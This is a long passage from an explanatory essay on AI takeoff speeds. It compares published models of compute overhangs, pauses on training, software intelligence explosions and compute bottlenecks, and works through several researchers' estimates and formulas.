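There is room for such improvements. A person uses about 100 watts, so the 1.1-gigawatt New Carlisle data centre uses as much power as 11 million people's bodies. But the comparison doesn't show how quickly AI could match human efficiency. The objection refutes the claim that change must be gradual as long as the best AIs use most of the world's chips. Altman claimed only that a smaller overhang makes a slow takeoff more likely, which can still be true.

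Labs cannot simply choose a slow takeoff either. A commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's post imagines two equally likely worlds. In one, the technology allows a fast takeoff anyway, and hurrying cuts humanity's chance of survival from 1 percent to zero. In the other, overhangs matter a lot, and hurrying raises the chance from 5 to 50 percent. Averaged over both worlds, the chance of survival is 25 percent with hurrying and 3 percent without it. The commenter made up these numbers for illustration, but they show how much the case for speed depends on overhangs being important and on AI being fairly easy to make safe.

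### Why short timelines might mean a faster takeoff

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough note, predicts the opposite relationship. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and predicts that progress afterwards would be slowest in the 2045 world.

AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or producing more of them, and companies will probably automate the quickest of these first. A new training method can be in use within weeks, while a chip factory takes years to build. If AI takes over its own research in 2027, software will probably drive the intelligence explosion that follows. If the explosion doesn't come until 2045, it is more likely to depend on making chips.

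Forethought also argues that the difficulty of improving AI affects progress in the same way before and after AGI. If each improvement is hard, expensive or slow, it takes longer to reach AGI and longer to get from AGI to superintelligence.

Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy puts numbers on this. His takeoff, from 20 percent to full automation of cognitive tasks, ends roughly where the interval to superintelligence begins. He estimates how much more effective compute the later system needs and divides by the speed at which developers add it:

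length of takeoff ≈ orders of magnitude still needed ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

His best guess is that the later system needs 10,000 times as much effective compute, or four orders of magnitude, though anything from one to eight seems plausible to him. In a simple version of the model, effective compute first grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, then by 0.4 once labs can no longer raise the share of the world's chips used for the largest training run. Growth averages 0.5 over the period, so takeoff lasts eight years.

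Modeling investment more carefully lengthens this to 12 years, and letting AI do a growing part of the research cuts it to five. When Davidson runs the model many times with different assumptions, the median is about three years. At today's rate of 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, the same gap would take 3.4 years to cross, not counting any speed-up from AI doing research.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's forecast of takeoff speed depends strongly on how difficult AGI is to train. His median assumption is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 operations, and with it he gives a 25 percent chance of a takeoff shorter than a year and a 50 percent chance of one shorter than three years. If the median were 10^31 operations, the chances would rise to 40 and 70 percent.

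If AGI is easy to build, takeoff is faster for two reasons. First, the gap can't be larger than the total distance left to AGI, so it must be small if that distance is short. Second, labs would still be using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff began, so they could cross much of the gap by taking a larger share. Most of the model's takeoffs of under a year happen partly this way, which gives some support to Altman's concern about unused chips.

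Davidson also expects less than a year between AGI and superintelligence, mainly because of the AI labour available for research. Algorithmic efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and he thinks AGI would multiply effort on software more than tenfold.

A large stock of chips could also speed up AI progress before AGI. If nobody could train AGI by about 2035, Davidson expected there to be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best AIs then available. Labs could let these systems think for longer or make many attempts at each problem, which might let them automate AI research about five years sooner. Some of the runtime overhang would then shorten the timeline instead of sitting unused until AGI.

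### Learning that AGI is easy is different from making it come sooner

Another result in Davidson's model seems to point the other way. If the difficulty of AGI stays the same, making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by three years. In a short takeoff, AI becomes useful only just before it reaches human level, so it has less time to help with research.

*For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines*, a post on the same forum, makes the same argument. In a gradual takeoff, earlier systems speed up research, attract money and free people to work on AI. The post's original title was "Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines". The author added the condition about difficulty after a reader pointed out that someone can expect a sudden takeoff next week or a gradual one between 2150 and 2200.

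Even the corrected claim depends on which milestone is assumed to arrive at the same time in both takeoffs. One commenter first supposes that AGI would arrive in year ten in both a gradual and a sudden takeoff. Useful early systems might then bring it forward to year five in the gradual one. If instead AI half as advanced as AGI arrives in year ten in both cases, AGI follows at once in the sudden takeoff. In the gradual one, it might follow in year 15, or halfway through year 12 with help from the early systems, which is still later than in the sudden takeoff. Another commenter notes that useful early AI brings AGI no closer if the field already has all the money and people it can use.

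Most of these claims are compatible, because a short timeline can be evidence of a fast takeoff even if deliberately shortening it would make takeoff slower. Someone who learns that AGI needs 10^31 operations instead of 10^36 should expect it sooner and also expect a faster takeoff, but buying more chips does not change how many operations AGI needs. Forethought is mostly describing what we could infer from a short timeline, while Altman is describing what a lab could achieve by hurrying.

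Whether hurrying slows takeoff depends on how the lab does it. The earlier formula, with training compute growing fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, gives a rough estimate of the effect of a sudden hundredfold increase in chips. If AGI takes a fixed amount of effective compute, the increase brings it forward by 1.7 years. Software would have become 6.5 times more efficient in that time, so developers reach AGI with algorithms 6.5 times less efficient than on the ordinary trend, but with 6.5 times as many chips. They can run more experiments and have more easy improvements left to find, both of which should shorten the interval to superintelligence.

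A discovery that makes algorithms a hundred times more efficient also saves 1.7 years, but developers then reach AGI with 15 times fewer chips and 15 times better algorithms than they would have had without it. The interval from AGI to superintelligence is probably longer, because they have fewer chips for experiments and perhaps fewer easy improvements left. If running AGI also took 15 times less compute, they could still run about as many copies.

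Higher spending can have either effect. If labs increase their training compute tenfold by renting chips from other users, AGI comes ten months sooner, when the world has about 2.5 times fewer chips. The labs have also used up a tenfold increase that they could otherwise have made after AGI. This case fits Altman's argument best. But if the money pays for new factories, the result is more like that of the sudden supply of chips.

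| Change | Date of AGI | Interval from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | Earlier | Probably shorter |
| Better algorithms | Earlier | Probably longer, unless the discovery goes far beyond what AGI needs |
| More spending on existing chips | Earlier | Probably longer |
| End of a cap on training | Earlier than if the cap had stayed, but later than if there had never been one | Shorter than without any cap, if labs can use the extra chips at once |

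The entries for the interval are less certain than those for the date. They assume that the shock comes well before AGI, because a large shock just before AGI could take a lab most of the way to superintelligence. They also depend on whether chips or researchers limit progress after AGI.

### A new learning method that needs few chips

The largest overhang would come from an algorithm that made nearly all existing AI hardware unnecessary for building AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes defends a version of the old scenario in which a small team builds a "brain in a box in a basement". In his scenario, the system uses very little compute and goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months.

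Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a different learning method, closer to how the human brain learns, rather than from scaling today's language models. He thinks this method will have a fairly simple core. Once it does anything impressive that language models can't, he expects only 0 to 30 person-years of further research before superintelligence. By his account, the AI 2027 scenario allows millions of person-years for the same step. He also points to about 100,000 neuroscience papers that researchers could consult if they got stuck.

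A rough calculation shows how large the overhang might be. A common estimate, which Epoch AI considers very uncertain, is that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, it performs about 10^24 operations in thirty years, or a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The New Carlisle data centre could perform 10^24 operations in an hour. If somebody found a method as efficient as the brain, companies could train and run it on a very large scale almost immediately.

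Greenblatt replies that before anyone matches the brain's efficiency, someone will have a method that needs perhaps a thousand times as much compute, and a large company will try it on a large cluster. By the same calculation, training would then take 10^27 operations, about twice as many as Grok 4's training took. He expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a single gaming chip. Developers could also combine the early system with language models, or train it on human examples, which would make the change more gradual.

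Byrnes answers that learning by imitation might only get in the way of the new method, and that early versions may do nothing language models can't already do. Others in the discussion disagree about whether evolution suggests that partial versions should work. Evolution built the brain through small changes, each useful in itself, but engineers who copy a steam engine part by part may find that nothing moves until they add the last one.

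Valuable inventions sometimes come much later than they could have. Byrnes's examples are wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and a baseball bat shape introduced in 2025, though he concedes that this is rare where the possible profit is extreme. AI is the clearest case of extreme profit today, so many people are already searching for such a method. That makes Greenblatt's scenario more likely, though it doesn't rule out Byrnes's.

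Greenblatt estimates from the training of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero that a strongly superhuman Go player takes 30 to 300 times as much compute to train as a skilled one. If compute grows fifteenfold a year, that increase takes 1.3 to 2.1 years. But if the first skilled version of a new method ran on a small cluster, its owner could get much of the increase by renting more chips. Greenblatt accepts that data centres built for language models would allow a quick expansion, but he still expects takeoff to last from six months to a few years.

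In Byrnes's scenario, a large increase in the supply of chips would hardly change the date of AGI, because AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet. The extra chips would still let companies run more copies of the AGI once somebody had the idea.

### Whether a pause leads to a surge

AI Impacts argues that a cap on the size of training runs leads to rapid progress later only if the cap ends suddenly (or labs find a way around it) and labs can then catch up to where they would have been without it. If they resume at the old rate, a one-year pause delays everything by a year and there is no surge. AI Impacts expects an outcome between these two.

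For example, suppose governments freeze the size of training runs when labs are a factor of ten short of AGI, while software keeps improving threefold a year. Without the cap, the labs would have reached AGI in ten months. With it, they need 2.1 years. If the world's stock of AI chips triples each year, there will be about four times as many chips to run AGI when it arrives as there would have been without the cap. A cap can therefore increase the runtime overhang even if nobody ever lifts it.

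If governments lift the cap at that point, and labs have enough chips to return to the old trend, the largest training run can grow 29-fold at once. That gives 1.2 years of progress, the same as the delay the cap caused, so in this extreme case the labs catch up completely. Capabilities that would have arrived over 15 months arrive in one training run.

Such a full recovery is unlikely for several reasons. A training run of 10^28 operations goes better if the same team did one of 10^27 the year before. Better models also bring in revenue, investors, talented staff and useful data, and help with research, so a lab that stops improving its models loses some of each. Investors might buy fewer chips if nobody could use them for larger models. Some algorithmic improvements appear only at large scale, so software might also improve more slowly under a cap.

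AI Impacts doubts that other technologies offer a good analogue, which would need a main input that kept growing until something external stopped developers from using more of it, followed by a return to normal. The closest evidence in AI is xAI's rapid entry, but xAI could learn from competitors who had already trained large models. After a worldwide pause, no developer would have such competitors to learn from.

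A cap could end suddenly if it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it after a rival country's breakthrough. AI Impacts suggests raising the cap gradually or replacing it with safety audits of large training runs, so that labs don't get all the unused compute at once.

Chan and colleagues propose several controls that would affect an overhang differently. One is a limit on how far capabilities may rise within a given period. If it stayed in force after AGI, it would slow both the build-up and the release of any overhang. They also propose that authorities, data centre operators and AI companies prepare ways to pause particular AI research workloads. The chips would remain in place during a pause, and a company could return them to research as soon as the pause ended, so the conditions for restarting would be as important as the ability to pause.

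Short pauses by single companies create very little overhang. At the fifteenfold rate, two weeks without progress leave a lab's effective compute about 10 percent below trend, and three months leave it at half the trend level. Competitors continue, so the world loses less progress than the lab does. If a company pauses only the release of its models and keeps training them, it may lose no progress, but the public will see a larger jump when it releases the next model.

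A pause that leads to a later surge is worthwhile only if the time gained before takeoff is worth more than the time lost during it. One commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's post guesses that gaining six months now would shorten takeoff by three months. On that guess, a pause is worthwhile if a month during takeoff is worth less than two months before it. Another commenter thinks time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for safety research. If so, a six-month pause would be worthwhile only if it shortened takeoff by less than about 18 days.

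## How AI that does AI research could accelerate its own progress

With millions of automated researchers running on its existing chips, a lab could search for better algorithms much faster than it does now. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more of these researchers, or more capable ones, which could improve the algorithms again. Because this software feedback loop needs no new chips, each cycle could take far less time than in a loop that requires making more chips.

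Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines whether such a loop would speed up or die out. To isolate the effect of software, they assume that the supply of chips stops growing once AI can do all AI research. Each software improvement then enlarges the AI workforce, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work.

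Most technologies with a feedback loop have not led to explosive growth, including computer chips, which engineers have used for decades to design better chips. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ because it could do nearly all the work of producing its successor. They calculate that under full automation, even today's efficiency gains would expand the AI workforce 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

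### The growth equation

The standard model comes from the economics of innovation, and Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithmic progress has the same form. With A as the quality of a lab's software, and research labour L in place of compute for experiments, it becomes

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × L^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which software improves. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β again measures how much harder ideas get to find. If β is 1, then each time software doubles in quality, the same researchers improve it at half the previous percentage rate.

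With human researchers, L does not depend on A. Once AI does all the research, it does. Suppose that software twice as good lets a lab run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Then L is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of software, which is c × A^(λ−β). A doubling of software therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because the workforce has doubled, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas have become harder to find. The returns to research effort compare the two forces:

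r = λ/β

Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The figures in the table are for a β of 1 and a first doubling that takes six months.

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 months | 7.4 | 9.1 | 11.2 | 13.8 | 47.5 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 30 months |
| 1.4 | 6 months | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 18.6 months |

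Even with r at 0.7, software becomes 32 times better in four years. With r at 1.4, the doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula gives infinitely good software after 25 months. Chan and colleagues accept that this is impossible and that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Ord adds that growth can head towards infinity only if the time needed to complete the loop shrinks towards zero.

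### Estimating r from human research

Nobody has yet watched AI do all AI research, so estimates of r come from the period when people did it. If software improved at a steady percentage rate while the number of researchers also grew steadily, the two forces must have been in balance. In that case, β times the growth rate of software equals λ times the growth rate of labour, and so

r = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research labour

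This ratio is the number of times software doubles each time research effort doubles. Eth and Davidson collected figures on software growth, the first half of the ratio.

| Field | What became more efficient | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2017 | Running | 15 months |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | Training | 16 months |
| Translation | Training | 4–6 months |
| The board game Go | Training | 4 months |
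| The video game Dota | Training | 25 days |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | Training | 8 months |
| Language models, since late 2021 | Cost of running | 3.6 months |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to language models and settle on a doubling time of about six months for both training and running. The eight-month estimate is probably too long because it leaves out improvements made after pretraining, while the 3.6-month estimate also includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1.

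Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated λ and β separately in three fields. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each field. The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 percent credible intervals are wide: 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

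Counting authors is a crude measure of research effort. Many of the ideas behind language models came from other fields, and a count that omits those fields will give the wrong r unless their workforces grew at the same rate. Most estimates also use training efficiency, although the number of AI researchers a lab can run depends more directly on how much compute each one needs to run.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tries to correct the second problem. The main evidence is that the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a graduate-level science test fell about 3.2-fold a year. Pooling this with three estimates of training efficiency gives 2.5-fold. Staff numbers at leading labs grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates, in logarithms, is

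r = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

The 95 percent interval for r runs from 0.45 to 2.52. A small change in either growth rate would move the central estimate below 1. Defining the workforce more broadly could raise the estimate a lot. If the workforce also included academics whose ideas the labs use, and this larger group grew only 1.5-fold a year, the same software progress would imply an r of 2.3.

| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
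|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Efficiency of AI models, mainly in running them (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Chess programs (Erdil and colleagues, cited by Tadepalli) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Tadepalli's model also drops the assumption that AI already does all the research. AI researchers then have to become more efficient and also take over the remaining human tasks fast enough that those tasks don't hold up progress. Tadepalli estimates how fast AI takes over these tasks from METR's time horizons and gets a return of 3.45, where anything above 1 is enough. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of simulations, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent.

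Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are noisy and come from the past. The simulations are more useful for showing that the speed of efficiency progress is the most important uncertainty. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress produces an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

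### Why the true r may be lower or higher

Labs' compute grew enormously over the years these estimates cover, which probably makes r look too high. Some of the best ideas, such as the Transformer, bring gains only at large scale. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers would lose this source of gains, and part of the apparent return to their effort would disappear.

Most estimates of r leave out progress after pretraining, such as gains from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better use of tools, and this has the opposite effect. They also tend to treat a better researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. If that is wrong, the model understates the value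 of gains in ability.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, quantifies each correction, starting from an estimate for computer vision.

| Correction | r after the correction |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Gains after pretraining count too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
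| No larger scale of hardware opens up new easy ideas | 1.7 |
| Researchers use up more easy ideas before 2030 | 1.2 |

Several of these corrections are little more than guesses, and any one of them is larger than the gap between the final value of r and 1. Davidson and Houlden therefore give r a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and estimate about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate at first. When they ignore gains in ability and count only reductions in the compute needed to run AI, they get an r between 1 and 2, which is close to Tadepalli's figure. The evidence slightly favours acceleration, but r could easily be below 1.

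### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work out how quickly progress would accelerate if r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's central values. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(−0.39), or about 76 percent, as long as the last. For progress to run ten times faster than at the start, software has to double about 8.5 times:

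log₂(10) ÷ 0.39 ≈ 8.5

Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings and assume that the first takes 4.5 months, an estimate of the current pace for training efficiency. The total is a geometric series:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

Most of the acceleration comes near the end. Nine doublings at today's pace would take about 40 months, so over the 17 months software improves on average only 2.4 times as fast as it does now. If r never fell, the formula would give infinitely good software less than two months after the ninth doubling. How far AI gets therefore depends almost entirely on when r starts to fall, and historical data cannot show when that will happen.

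By the same calculation, a sudden gain from better data could also shorten the interval. Suppose that, just after AI takes over the research, a new archive or training method makes software eight times better overnight. The lab would skip the first three doublings, which are the slowest, and save about ten of the 17 months. If r were below 1, the first doublings would be the quickest, and skipping them would save a smaller share of the time.

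The weakest number in the calculation is λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because researchers get in each other's way. In Tadepalli's model, λ cannot exceed 1, and Davidson and Houlden use 0.6. With λ at 0.6 and r unchanged, each doubling takes 89 percent as long as the last, and progress takes about three years to become ten times faster. By then software would be about a million times better, so r would have to stay high for much longer. The choice of λ can therefore change the estimated speed of the explosion by a factor of two, even if r stays the same.

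The calculation may be too cautious in one respect. It starts from today's pace of progress, which assumes that handing research over to millions of AIs would make no immediate difference.

### Forethought's forecast

Davidson and Houlden imagine AI that replaces each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company then has 900 times as much research labour, but its software improves less than 900 times as fast because experiments still need compute. In their simple model, thinking 30 times faster multiplies the speed of progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because some of the work overlaps. Together these immediately make progress about 15 times faster.

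Other methods give speed-ups of between 5 and 28 times for AI of roughly this kind. Davidson and Houlden choose a lower estimate, with a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AIs will already have found many of the easy improvements.

They also estimate how far software can improve. They suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 operations, while a human brain performs about 10^24 in thirty years. Software could then become about 10,000 times more efficient just by matching the brain's efficiency, though they allow for a gain of anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 times.

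Davidson and Houlden think the brain itself is far from the limit. People see very few examples relative to the number of connections in their brains, spend little of their lives studying any one subject, and depend on slow biological signals. They guess that this leaves room for another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. Adding the two ranges gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, which they call a massive uncertainty. At the recent rate of progress, which they put at tenfold a year, that is 6 to 16 years of AI progress. In their simulations, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit, so if it starts at 1.2, progress begins to slow about a sixth of the way there.

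| Amount of AI progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

A year of progress here means all the progress AI made in a recent year, from both more compute and better software. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software. If compute stays fixed, software must therefore improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in one year.

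Davidson and Houlden's main results come mostly from the initial speed-up they assume. That speed-up is above a factor of 6 in 60 percent of cases and above a factor of 20 in 17 percent, almost exactly the chances they report for three and ten years of progress. The feedback loop changes the totals very little because progress accelerates in some simulations and slows in others. In their median case, each doubling at first takes 97 percent as long as the last, compared with 76 percent in Chan and colleagues' calculation.

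This may not amount to superintelligence. Three years of progress took AI from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and another three led to o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model. Davidson and Houlden, using an estimate by Greenblatt, suggest that six years of progress could turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts into 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Fitting those six years into one would require software to improve 12 times as fast as before. The initial speed-up alone is that large in about a third of cases.

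Davidson and Houlden present their view as a middle one between Bostrom, who found a transition of days or weeks plausible, and Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. In a variant of their model where AI takes over research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from about 20 to about 30 percent. The variant starts earlier, when more easy ideas remain, so it uses a higher r and more distant limits.

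### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project models the loop in terms of the quality of AI researchers instead of their number. The main variable is research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. The model starts with an automated coder, then moves to an AI whose taste matches the best human researcher's, and then to AGI. The group defines an AI as superintelligent if its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

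Once AI writes all the code, further improvements in coding help little, because a shortage of compute holds up experiments. A lab can then speed up mainly by choosing better experiments, a skill known as research taste. As in the growth equation, progress accelerates if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In some simulations, AI goes from matching the best researcher to superintelligence in months, while in others the acceleration stops and AI reaches superintelligence only after labs get more chips.

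With Lifland's settings, the December 2025 model gave a 26 percent chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year. Lifland raised this to 30 percent, partly because labs with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves, which counteracts the delay from counting training time. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster in the group, limits how long the step from the automated coder to AGI can take in his simulations. In a quarter of them, he sets a minimum of six months, in case the model omits some delay. In three quarters, he sets a maximum of two, five or ten years, because AI would eventually help to make more chips. All these forecasts assume that labs go as fast as is technically feasible, with no pauses or regulation.

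In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, was faster, going from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. The group now judges that AI has advanced 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. That is impressive for a forecast many people thought absurd, but the comparison covers only the years before the explosion, so it doesn't test the takeoff forecast.

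METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats coding and research taste as a single skill. It therefore forecasts when AI will automate research, but not the later step to superintelligence. METR also criticises the AI Futures Project's model for being extremely sensitive to one assumption about time horizons, which could move the forecast date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since added two other ways of estimating that date, based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and all three give similar results. This makes the start of the intelligence explosion a little more certain, but how long it would last remains as uncertain as before.

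### Why the forecasts differ

Surveys of experts have settled little. Davidson and Houlden cite one in which five AI researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress with the 900-fold increase in labour. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. When they estimated each source of speed-up separately, the geometric mean rose to 14, even though this was nearly the same question. Results from larger surveys about when AGI will arrive also depend on how the question is posed. The AI Futures Project notes that in a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

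The forecasts also start and end at different points.

| Forecast | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Full automation of AI research | Progress ten times faster | 17 months if r stays high |
| Forethought | Full automation, with 900 times the labour | Three years of progress | About a 60% chance within a year |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland, December 2025) | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% chance within a year, 60% within three |
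| AI 2027 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | About a year |

Lifland's forecast requires more progress than Forethought's, because it starts before AI has good research taste and ends at superintelligence. But it also includes growth in compute and AI's help in making chips, both of which Forethought leaves out. These differences partly cancel, so the similarity between the two 60 percent figures is no evidence that either is right.

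None of the four forecasts measures the time from AGI to superintelligence, and part of the explosion could be over before AGI arrived. If r were still above 1 at that point, the slowest doublings would already be over, so the remaining time would be shorter than these forecasts suggest. If r had fallen below 1 by then, the slowest doublings would still be to come.

The largest disagreement about speed is over the first months after automation. A lab that gets a 32-fold speed-up could make 16 years of AI progress in a year even if r were exactly 1, provided that software had that much room to improve. With only a twofold speed-up, it would progress at about today's pace. Davidson and Houlden consider both speed-ups plausible, and which one a lab would get depends mainly on how much 900 times the labour can achieve with the same number of chips.

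## How the length of takeoff depends on compute

More compute after AGI would almost certainly shorten the interval to superintelligence. In most published models, a lab with ten times as many chips would go through takeoff between two and eight times faster. An increase years before AGI would shorten the interval much less, and perhaps not at all, because it would mainly make AGI arrive sooner. The size of the effect depends on how the AIs doing the research use chips, which they need both to run and to test their ideas.

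### When compute only runs AI researchers

Suppose for now that ideas need no testing, so a lab uses all its research compute to run AI researchers. Ord writes the speed of software progress in this case as

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

where C is compute and δ is the productivity of a single researcher. As before, A is the quality of software, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how much harder ideas get to find. The time it takes to improve software from one level to another is the sum of the times for all the small steps in between:

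time = (1 ÷ C^λ) × ∫ dA ÷ (δ × A^(1+λ−β))

Compute appears only in the first factor. If the lab has s times as many chips, every later stretch of progress takes 1/s^λ as long. The table shows the effect of a tenfold increase.

| λ | Takeoff is faster by a factor of | A three-year takeoff would last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 18 months |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 11 months |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 9 months |
| 0.8 | 6.3 | 6 months |
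| 1.0 | 10 | 4 months |

Davidson and Houlden use a λ of 0.6. If λ were 1.40, Ho and Whitfill's average, ten times as many chips would make takeoff 25 times faster, which is another reason to think 1.40 is too high.

A sudden increase in compute can hasten an explosion in software progress, but it cannot determine whether one happens. Extra chips do not change r, the returns to research effort, because r is λ divided by β and neither depends on compute. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* treats research effort as the stock of compute multiplied by the efficiency of AI. In that model, software progress explodes only if r is above 1, however large the stock is. Tadepalli's conditions for an explosion do not depend on the amount of compute either.

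That matters less if superintelligence is close. In the earlier example with r at 0.7, the first doubling of software takes six months and five doublings take 47.5. With ten times the compute, the first takes 1.2 months and all five take 9.5. If r is 1.4 and there is no extra compute, the same five doublings take 18.6 months. Progress in the high-compute case still slows with each doubling, and the case with the higher r catches up after about eight doublings, 22 months in. If superintelligence needs less than this 256-fold improvement in software, ten times the compute gets there sooner than doubling r would.

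The simple formula overstates the effect of a shock if compute is growing anyway. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the pace of research depends on the square root of research compute, so four times as much compute doubles the pace. A lab at full speed takes 18 months to get from an automated coder to AI that beats top experts. Its compute doubles every six months, so it would grow eightfold in that time even without a shock. A fourfold jump at the start would shorten the 18 months to about 11, whereas the simple formula gives nine. A tenfold jump would shorten them to about eight, whereas the formula gives less than six.

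Extra chips also don't help with tasks that AI cannot yet do. In Tadepalli's model, human researchers do those tasks, which limits what any amount of AI labour can achieve. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited chips would raise research capacity to at most about six times what humans could manage alone. If it can do 90 percent, the limit is about 370 times. The same shock therefore has a much larger effect once AI can do nearly all the research.

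The formula may understate the effect in one respect. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex ideas. If so, a large jump in compute could make new easy improvements available and raise r for a while, which might start an explosion that would not otherwise have happened.

### Experiments as a bottleneck

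AI research relies largely on experiments, which use a lot of compute. How much a shortage of experiments would hold back a huge AI workforce depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily labour can replace compute. Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute. A lab minimising its costs will then use twice as much compute per researcher if σ is 1, more than twice as much if σ is above 1, and less than twice as much if σ is below 1.

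Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1. More researchers can then make up for a lack of chips, for example by designing experiments more carefully or testing ideas on smaller models. If σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and adding more of one has limited benefit without more of the other.

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett argue that software progress needs both thought and experimental data, which are complements. They argue that a software explosion would therefore last only until a chip shortage stopped it. AI could help make more chips, but only if companies used it throughout the chip industry and probably in much of the wider economy.

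Epoch AI has no direct estimate of σ for AI research, so it borrows one from American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. It says a value this low would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Of the kinds of software it has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. Researchers have also automated much of their programming and laboratory work in the past without science suddenly speeding up. Epoch AI concedes that this evidence is poor, and the growth rates could match for other reasons.

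### How fast could research go with a fixed number of chips?

Tom Davidson turns the argument into numbers in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He uses a standard formula from economics, with labour and compute given equal weight:

speed = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

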